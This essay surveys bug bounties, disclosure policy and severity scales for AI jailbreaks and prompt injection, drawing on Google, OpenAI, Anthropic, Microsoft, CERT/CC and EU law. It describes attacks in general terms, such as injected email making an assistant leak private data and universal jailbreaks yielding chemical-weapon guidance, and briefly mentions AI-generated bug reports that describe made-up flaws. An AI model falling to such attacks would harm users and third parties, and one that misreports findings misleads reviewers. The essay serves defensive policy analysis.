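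Bounties add more when outsiders find different flaws from employees. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 25,000 security reports from 14 years of Chromium and 6,000 from ten years of Firefox, and found that the two groups reported significantly different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, for example, employees most often reported buffer errors, while outsiders most often reported use-after-free bugs. The flaws that attackers had exploited were more often severe than the ones outsiders reported, though the researchers could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

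A report is worth most if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) estimated that 12.7% of a set of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities had been found independently by more than one party. If p = 12.7% in Rescorla's formula, announcing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if secret exploitation would do almost seven times as much damage as the attacks that follow the announcement.

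That threshold is probably too strict. An attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet doesn't appear in the data, and people have little reason to report a flaw that someone has already patched, so the true chance of rediscovery is higher. Browsers also now update themselves, which has reduced the damage after an announcement. Atefi and colleagues also found that rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report. They infer that the pool of easy flaws is limited, while other flaws may stay hidden for a long time. A bounty program can clear out the easy ones, which less skilled attackers are most likely to find.

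### Which AI flaws earn a bounty

Many AI companies have no way to receive a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, using data up to August 2025, and found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). The gap was mostly among smaller kinds of vendor, since only 8% of model providers lacked a channel. About 40% of vendors ran a bounty program.

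Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies accepted reports of prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions, and of jailbreaking in 3 of 11. These numbers are small, and a company that doesn't mention jailbreaks might still accept a report of one. Companies agreed much more when their policies described a flaw by its result. All nine mentions of unauthorized access to data and all eight of bypassing permissions were in scope.

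Google's terms show the reasoning behind this pattern. Brown, a security engineer at Google, and Jaycox, a policy lawyer there, reviewed the first year of its bounties for generative AI. According to Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company had received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000. It excluded jailbreaks for three reasons:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge.
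- It is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, and Google pays only the first reporter.
- The number of possible jailbreaks for a model may be infinite, and stopping them all may be infeasible.

The argument about the user's own session works when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when they get its help with a weapon, because the weapon would harm people who never used the product. The other two reasons are harder to answer.

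In 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bounty program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are not in scope on their own. But Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data, so an injection that makes an assistant leak a user's mail should qualify because of the leak. By the time of the move, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. It had awarded over $400,000 at a single invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, so if the total includes those rewards, very little of it came from the standing offer.

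OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. The program excludes jailbreaks but covers prompt injections that make a user's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also covers ways to evade account bans and limits on automation. Those controls keep a persistent attacker from making unlimited attempts.

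The 50% rule addresses a problem Google's staff had already run into. Brown and Jaycox explain that if an attack fails when they try it, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works once in a hundred times. An attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so a reviewer can reject a false claim quickly. For an attack with a claimed success rate of 1%, the reviewer would need about 345 failures in a row to be equally sure. The rule also excludes some dangerous attacks. If an injection works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, a stranger who sends ten emails has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

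OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in a private program. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into an ongoing one and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. A researcher earns it by finding a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety tests. Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic has been more open to jailbreak reports. Piao and colleagues say it expanded its bounty program because it believed safeguards would improve with attention. For example, it accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5.

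Conventional flaws still seem to earn more than AI flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top reward in its bug bounty program to $172,000 with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times what it offers for a universal biological jailbreak. Piao and colleagues found in 2025 that, of the 33 programs that published rewards for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, but none paid more for them than for the worst conventional flaws.

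### Counting jailbreaks

A company that pays only the first person to report a flaw needs a way to tell whether two reports describe the same one. If the flaw is an unchecked buffer, engineers can look at the code and see whether one fix stops both attacks. If it does, both attacks used the same flaw.

Nobody can identify the part of a model that lets a jailbreak through, and thousands of differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness. A lab could retrain its classifier on the first prompt and see which of the others stop working. But the result would depend on how the lab retrained it, and researchers would have to wait for the retraining to find out whether they would be paid.

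Simpler rules also have problems. If a lab pays for every new wording, someone can use a model to produce thousands of variations on one trick. If the lab pays only once for each technique, researchers have little reason to report a variation that gets around the fix, which the lab needs to know about.

OpenAI avoids much of this difficulty by reserving the full reward for a universal jailbreak, rather than a prompt that works on only one question. This is affordable only if universal jailbreaks are rare. Timm and colleagues could find universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, by their own definition, for about $58 each. If xAI had offered $50,000 for each one, it would have faced an enormous bill. Microsoft was in a similar position when it excluded plentiful Windows flaws from its first bounties. A company with many easy flaws should first find and fix them through its own testing, then use a bounty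 to look for the rest.

A software bounty pays for removing one flaw from a finite program, though a company shouldn't expect the reports to stop. Walshe and Simpson followed six HackerOne bounty programs and found that, after an initial rush, reports kept arriving at a roughly constant rate, perhaps because the companies kept changing their products. The supply of jailbreaks may never shrink, but paying for one still gives an AI lab a new example to train on and evidence of how hard its safeguards are to beat.

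That evidence comes from the researchers who decide whether to try. Suppose that an attempt to find a universal jailbreak costs a researcher c in time and computing, and succeeds with probability q. It pays, on average, only if

q × $50,000 > c

If a reward goes unclaimed for a long time, the people who know about it have either tried and failed or expect to lose money by trying. Either explanation suggests the safeguards are strong, but only if enough skilled people can take part. OpenAI's application process and confidentiality agreement exclude some skilled people. Experts outside Anthropic's paid program found the universal jailbreak of its two-stage classifiers.

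Labs could also pay for new attack techniques. In 2013 Microsoft paid James Forshaw $100,000 for a new way around the protections that make Windows flaws hard to exploit. His finding could help its engineers strengthen those protections against many flaws at once. A lab could likewise offer its largest reward for a kind of jailbreak its testers had never seen, and little or nothing for rewordings of a known one. Microsoft already does something similar with Copilot and may refuse to pay for a type of flaw once it is working on a broad solution.

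### Reports written by machines

Companies also have to pay people to read the reports. If a program pays a bounty b for each valid report, spends r on checking every report it receives, and finds that a fraction v are valid, then

cost per valid report = b + r / v

In the first year of Google's generative AI bounties, about one report in six led to a fix, similar to the rate in its other programs. If checking a report takes $200 of staff time, the company spends $1,200 on checking for each useful report. If only one report in a hundred is useful, that rises to $20,000, regardless of the size of the bounty.

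Language models have made worthless reports easy to write. On October 1, 2026, Google announced that it was suspending the bounty for its open-source software because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The program had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw since 2022, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google plans to redesign the program and give an update in early 2027. Its other bounties remain open, as does the part of this one that covers attacks on the software supply chain. Google had warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some of which described flaws that a model had made up, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

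Accurate reports can also cause trouble, because people using similar tools find the same flaws. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes a recent increase in duplicates, and cases where outsiders reported a flaw just before the company's own tools would have found it. Mozilla now gives its automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before an outsider can claim a reward for it. It also requires reports to include a simple test case that reproduces the problem. For a memory error, staff can run the test in a version of Firefox that detects such errors, instead of reading a long argument about why the code might be unsafe.

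Software bounties may change more as AI tools improve. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects these tools to remove the obvious flaws in software first, leaving subtle ones that take more computing to find. He is unsure whether anyone will ever solve prompt injection. If he is right, outsiders will report fewer easily found flaws to software companies, while AI labs may continue to receive many such reports. Companies can also run the tools themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was bringing in researchers from a security firm, Cathedral, to attack its systems using OpenAI's own models.

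AI labs are exposed to the same flood of reports, and a model can write the jailbreaks as well as describe them. But a chatbot jailbreak is easy to test because it is text. A lab can require researchers to submit their exact prompts, then run them many times against a fixed set of questions and have another model grade the answers before a person reads anything. The grader is the weak point, since an answer can look dangerous but be useless. Prompt injections in agents take more work to check because staff have to recreate the planted text, the agent's tools and a realistic user account, then run the whole task enough times to see whether the attack works half the time.

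## Disclosure rules and severity ratings

Software companies and researchers argued for years over who besides the vendor should be told about a flaw, and when. Most eventually accepted coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. They also adopted shared names for flaws and a shared severity score. AI labs have not settled any of this for jailbreaks, although they and their critics made several proposals in 2026.

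### From private reports to deadlines

In November 1988 a worm disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The center takes reports of flaws, helps the affected vendors agree on fixes, and publishes advisories.

Some vendors ignored flaws that were reported to them privately, so in the 1990s researchers began posting complete details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice called full disclosure. They argued that only embarrassment made vendors write patches, and that administrators needed the details to protect themselves until a patch was available. Vendors replied that attackers could use the details too. In October 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response center said that published details had helped the worms' creators,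 and called the practice "information anarchy".

Publishing a flaw helps attackers, but it also makes vendors work faster. Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component used by a great many Java programs, became public on December 9, 2021. According to ITPro's *Log4Shell*, the security company Check Point counted 40,000 attempts to exploit it in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days. In a 2010 study of patch release times, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate the effect on vendors. They found that publishing a flaw made a vendor that hadn't yet patched it an estimated nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. This supports deadlines only indirectly, because the study measured the effect of publication itself, while a deadline works if the vendor believes that publication will follow.

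Coordinated disclosure keeps the threat of publication but gives the vendor time to fix the flaw first. CERT/CC's guide, excerpted in HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes the finder as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, made the delay predictable. It gives a vendor 90 days, then normally publishes the details even if no patch exists. If the vendor patches the flaw in time, the team waits 30 days after the patch so that people can install it.

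Anthropic sets disclosure deadlines when its models find flaws in other companies' software. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* reports that Anthropic will shorten its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting with those it reports in January 2027.

### Names and scores for software flaws

If two vendors describe the same flaw differently, a customer can't tell whether she has one problem or two. Since 1999 the nonprofit MITRE has run the CVE list, which gives each publicly known flaw a single identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell.

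Many flaws on the list also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). ProperSky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score* explains that the score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much the attacker could then read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or stop the system from working (availability). Log4Shell scored 10 (Beraud, 2024).

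CVSS has lasted as a common language for severity, but it has been a poor way to set priorities. A high score doesn't mean that anyone is exploiting the flaw, or that a particular company is exposed to it. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a history of these scores in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing federal patching deadlines on CVSS scores. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

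### What happens to a jailbreak report

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) argue that people who find jailbreaks have almost nowhere safe to report them. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for labs before release.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. The company's bounty terms excluded "model issues" and gave an email address for them. He emailed screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google and Meta also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google offers feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them but could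 complain only about a particular answer. They found no place to explain a jailbreak method and no way to learn whether anyone would act on the complaint.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons through private bounty programs whose confidentiality agreements have no end date. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the program without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. But under coordinated disclosure, a researcher typically stays silent for a few months and can privately warn other affected companies during that time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the labs' agreements don't clearly permit such warnings.

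Software companies have also begun to attach confidentiality agreements to their bounties, and security researchers have objected. Moussouris asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Signing may also restrict where else researchers can report a flaw, since CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* warn them to consider any such agreement before reporting to the center.

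A researcher who refuses to sign has little legal protection, because trying to get harmful answers from a model usually violates the lab's terms of use. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but TechInformed's *cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* points out that this internal guidance gives researchers no enforceable right.

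Labs also decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often using criteria researchers can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Although Gleave has contacts at many labs, he and Barton-Cooper say labs still dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. They want labs to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed an independent panel to settle disputes between researchers and AI vendors.

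Much of this evidence is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own experience, and people who look for jailbreaks stand to gain from better disclosure terms. The terms themselves are stronger evidence because the two quote them directly.

Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. The program doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not because cyberattacks are less dangerous than weapons. They may be right about the motive, but there is a case for stricter secrecy about biological weapons, because nobody can recall a pathogen the way a company can repair its network after a cyberattack.

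### The case for secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the lab has fixed it gives attackers a working method, which is the labs' best argument for confidentiality. The danger also lasts longer than with most software flaws, because a variant of the published prompt may get past the lab's fix, and the original may still work on another company's model.

Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programs are therefore the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if fixes take a long time, Google's engineers would still need to know what to work on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some labs prefer not to receive reports because a record of known dangers could help someone sue them.

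The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the exact prompt secret, perhaps permanently. It is a much weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed, and no reason to stop a researcher from warning another lab. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make roughly this distinction in their version of the agreement, which would still cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let researchers inform governments and other affected labs. General descriptions would still carry some risk, since an attacker who knows what kind of trick worked has less searching to do.

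Only some flaws in a model need to be reported to its developer before they are made public. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to giving developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and of serious weaknesses in safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons. The policy puts most other unwanted behavior in a separate category. Users need to know if a chatbot gives unreliable answers, for instance, and an attacker could do very little with that information.

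### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It earns the top score of 4 if the answers match an expert's work, or greatly speed up an expert, and misuse would have severe consequences.
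- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

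The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the total seems too low for the danger, for example because the lab has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.

Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, which helps explain why it adds the scores. Suppose that one more point on any axis makes a jailbreak k times as dangerous. Then

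danger is proportional to k^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

and adding points has the same effect as multiplying the danger. This goes wrong for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. It could collect many points for being broad, easy and famous, although it does no harm. Anthropic therefore stops the scoring when capability gain is zero and assigns CJS-0.

Log4Shell shows how capability gain depends on the date. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find this flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious, because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today rates CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing. The flaw's CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS rates the flaw in the logging component, while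 CJS rates the jailbreak used to find it.

The scale would probably have supported Anthropic's position in June. If other available models could write the same exploit code, as the company found, the capability gain was at or near zero. But officials might have chosen a different comparison, and the draft does not make clear which tools count as available to attackers.

Because the scale measures jailbreaks against existing tools, their ratings also depend on what other companies release. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, anyone can use it, so jailbreaks of better-protected models are rated less severe. The lower ratings make sense when a better-protected lab is deciding how urgently to respond. But they would mislead anyone trying to judge whether AI was making attackers more dangerous overall, because the ratings could fall while attackers grew stronger.

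Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability score, so a confidentiality agreement can lower the severity rating of the jailbreaks it covers. The lower rating is fair while the technique stays secret, but other people may find it independently, as they do with software flaws. A lab that postponed a fix because of the low score would be relying on nobody else finding the technique.

### Other ways to rate an AI flaw

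CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic published its draft. Microsoft classifies flaws in its AI products by severity.

| Scale | What it rates | What makes the rating worse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A software flaw | Easier to exploit, more damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability | 0 to 10 |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | A jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks | More capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
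| CNAS | A jailbreak in any field | More universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion | An assessment to guide the government's response |
| Microsoft | A flaw in an AI system | Access to other users' data or powers, with no action needed from the victim | Low, moderate, important or critical |

Three of CNAS's axes are close to Anthropic's. Universality corresponds to breadth, diffusion to discoverability, and unlocks (how dangerous the model's answers are) to capability gain. CNAS adds a depth axis, which measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while an agent carries out a long task. This is useful because a real cyberattack takes many steps.

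CNAS also wants the government to rate jailbreaks. The Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, assess it and decide what to publish. Labs would no longer be the only ones rating their own flaws, but they would have to trust officials to judge consistently. In June, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak.

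Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker achieves. An injection is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. It is rated important, one level lower, if the user has to click something. Microsoft would rate a flaw critical, for example, if a stranger's email made a user's assistant send out her bank statements without any action from her. Its security staff could rate the flaw much as they would one in ordinary software, since the attack has a victim and a definite loss.

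Microsoft doesn't give severity ratings to harmful content, such as instructions for a weapon. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the answer was and whether the information was already available. These factors resemble capability gain, but they don't produce a score that a researcher could compare with another company's.

Resilient Cyber criticizes Anthropic's severity axes for leaving out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has a similar weakness. Most organizations didn't adjust CVSS ratings to their own circumstances, and the newsletter expects the same with Anthropic's.

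It also argues that the companies whose models are being rated shouldn't own the scale, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP. Its author helped found AIVSS, OWASP's competing system, but the concern is reasonable regardless. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). An industry-wide scale could spare researchers from translating between labs' ratings, but the industry would still be rating its own models.

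### One flaw in several companies' models

The person who finds a jailbreak may have tested only one of the models it works on. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report flaws aren't "looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness. If 20 researchers each find a flaw that affects ten developers, they have to file 200 reports to warn everyone, or 20 if a coordinator passes each report on to the affected developers.

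Disclosure timing is harder to manage than paperwork. Suppose a jailbreak works on two labs' models. One lab fixes it in a week and lets the researcher publish, but the other needs a month. Attackers have about three weeks to use the published method against the second lab. The first lab has little commercial reason to wait for a competitor, or even to warn it. A coordinator can notify all the affected labs at once and hold them to the same publication date. CERT/CC already does this for software, and its document *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes helping when only some of the affected vendors respond to the person who reported the flaw.

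Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share information about such flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use it. The agreement doesn't give outside researchers a place to send reports, and the Forum treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security agencies and independent databases. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53. Eight systems coordinated with other organizations, and only three let people report anonymously. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have had the same flaw.

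The forms also left out details that recipients need. Developers said they need to know the model's version and whether the person reporting the flaw used it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Just two forms asked whether the flaw was already public, a detail that helps staff decide what to handle first.

The researchers then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reporter answers a few opening questions and fills in at least six required fields. FLARE-AI then suggests which developers, agencies and databases should receive the report, and produces a version that the recipients' software can read. The reporter chooses the recipients and can download the report without sending it. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports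 centrally, since a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

One of its routes leads to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate software flaws. CERT/CC staff review each report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action. McIlvenny says they can also issue CVE identifiers for AI flaws, so that companies building products on a model learn of the problem. Because a CVE identifier is supposed to refer to one flaw, staff will have the same trouble with duplicate jailbreaks that bounty programs have.

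Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was a demonstration when it was released on July 1 and delivered reports to only a few organizations. Its developers had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes. One of its routes may also need rebuilding. A notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* announced that CISA would accept reports only through a new platform, VINCE-NT, after November 17, 2026. Researchers can still reach CERT/CC through the older VINCE, but they must use VINCE-NT if they want CISA to act.

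CERT/CC can't force a lab to cooperate, and it doesn't take every case. According to its *Report a Vulnerability*, CERT/CC gives priority to flaws that affect several vendors and to industries that are new to disclosure, so a jailbreak that works on several labs' models should qualify on both counts. Choosing a publication date would be hard if one of the affected models were open-weight, because some downloaded copies would never be fixed.

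## What pushes vendors and labs to change

A company can use a severity score to judge how urgent a flaw is, but fixing the flaw still costs money, and preventing the next one usually costs more. In the 1990s, software vendors had little to gain from spending that money. Customers were the first to give them a reason to, and governments followed. AI labs now face pressure from both, though customers care much more about prompt injection than about jailbreaks.

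### Why insecure software sold well

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering. His first example was disputed cash machine withdrawals, where American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, so banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

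Software vendors were in the same comfortable position as the British banks, because their licenses typically disclaimed liability for any damage the product caused. Much of the damage also fell on people who had never bought the product. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who pointed out that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon. *Information Security Economics* describes how Camp and Wolfram compared the problem to air pollution. Someone who connects an insecure PC to the internet, like someone who burns coal, bears only part of the harm. Camp and Wolfram proposed trading vulnerability credits the way companies trade carbon credits.

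Buyers couldn't easily reward a careful vendor, because they couldn't see how secure a product was. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good ones worth $3,000 and half are bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer will offer the average:

½ × $3,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $2,000

Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will offer less than a good car is worth. Owners of good cars won't accept that, so only bad cars remain on sale and the price falls to $1,000, the value of a bad car. A vendor that spent heavily on security would likewise have had trouble charging for it.

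Official certificates were supposed to help buyers judge how secure a product was. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the evaluator, so they had a reason to pick whoever would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and thought the scheme had failed in all of them.

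Speed mattered more than quality to software vendors. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and leaving is expensive for customers who have built their work around it, so the first vendor to win a large following often keeps it. Anderson therefore considered "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" a perfectly rational policy. Strict security would also have annoyed outside developers, whose programs attracted users to Windows.

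Even a rich customer could not make up for this by testing products itself. Suppose Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A government that tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1%, so there is only a 1% chance that it has found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own assumptions, but the attacker has the advantage with either figure.) Vendors could do better by removing many bugs at once. If half the bugs were stack overflows, a new compiler might remove all of those.

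### Customers who could leave

In September 2001 the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both the Code Red and Nimda worms to look immediately for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Gates sent his memo four months later. In March 2002 John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, told USA Today that the Air Force would give its business to suppliers of more secure software.

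The threat to switch was credible because customers had a good alternative in Apache, a free web server that already ran more websites than Microsoft's. Anderson notes that, in theory, a vendor's customer base is worth what it would cost all those customers to switch, so a vendor whose customers can switch cheaply has much more to lose from a bad reputation. The timing suggests that customers' complaints mattered a great deal, but Microsoft was also paying for emergency patches and support calls, and nobody can say how much it would have changed just to avoid those costs.

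### How the pressure lapsed

Two decades later, Microsoft's customers had moved much of their email and many of their login systems onto its cloud services, which are far harder to replace than a web server. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins. They read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department, which noticed the break-in before Microsoft did.

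The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, reported in April 2024 that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft had not replaced a key from 2016 and still could not explain how the hackers had obtained it. The board judged that the company had drifted away from the Gates memo and suggested that it put off new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

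Microsoft had already announced a Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the break-in became public. It expanded the program in May 2024, a month after the board's report, and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had in 2002. By September 2024, the company said, the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative. Neither the staffing figure nor the pay change shows whether Microsoft's cloud became harder to break into. Microsoft now also publishes guidance under the initiative on threat modeling for AI systems and layered defenses for agents.

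In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

### From pledges to law

The American government first tried persuasion. In May 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched the Secure by Design pledge with 68 software companies, and more than 200 others later joined. Signers promised to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as getting rid of default passwords and reducing whole classes of flaw, but faced no penalty for failing. The two officials most closely associated with the campaign, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025. That June, President Trump canceled a plan to make federal software suppliers file machine-readable evidence of secure development. The plan would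 have used the government's power as a customer, which had helped push Microsoft to change in 2002.

The European Union made security a legal requirement through its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most software and connected devices sold there. The security requirements apply from December 11, 2027, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Products already on the market by that date are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

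The duty to report began earlier, on September 11, 2026, and covers old products too. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In late July, ENISA's reporting website had not opened or been publicly tested, according to the security bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026). It opened on the day the duty began, and companies still have to type each report into a web form.

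The Act fits AI products unevenly. It covers a company's servers only if a product needs them to work, as when a mobile app depends on its developer's database, the Act's own example. The model behind a chatbot's phone app is therefore probably covered, but a chatbot available only through a website may not be. According to *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, products must have no known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit in practice. A strict reading could bar every AI email assistant, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection. A regulator could more sensibly apply the rule to the program around the model, for instance by checking whether a stranger's email can make the assistant send out private files. The Act is much less relevant when a user gets weapon instructions from a chatbot, because this doesn't compromise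 anyone's device or data.

The EU has also changed its rules on who pays when a product causes harm. Since 1985, victims have had to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The 2024 update, described in the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, explicitly counts software as a product, and manufacturers can't reduce their liability by pointing out that an attacker contributed to the harm. Member countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the update into national law.

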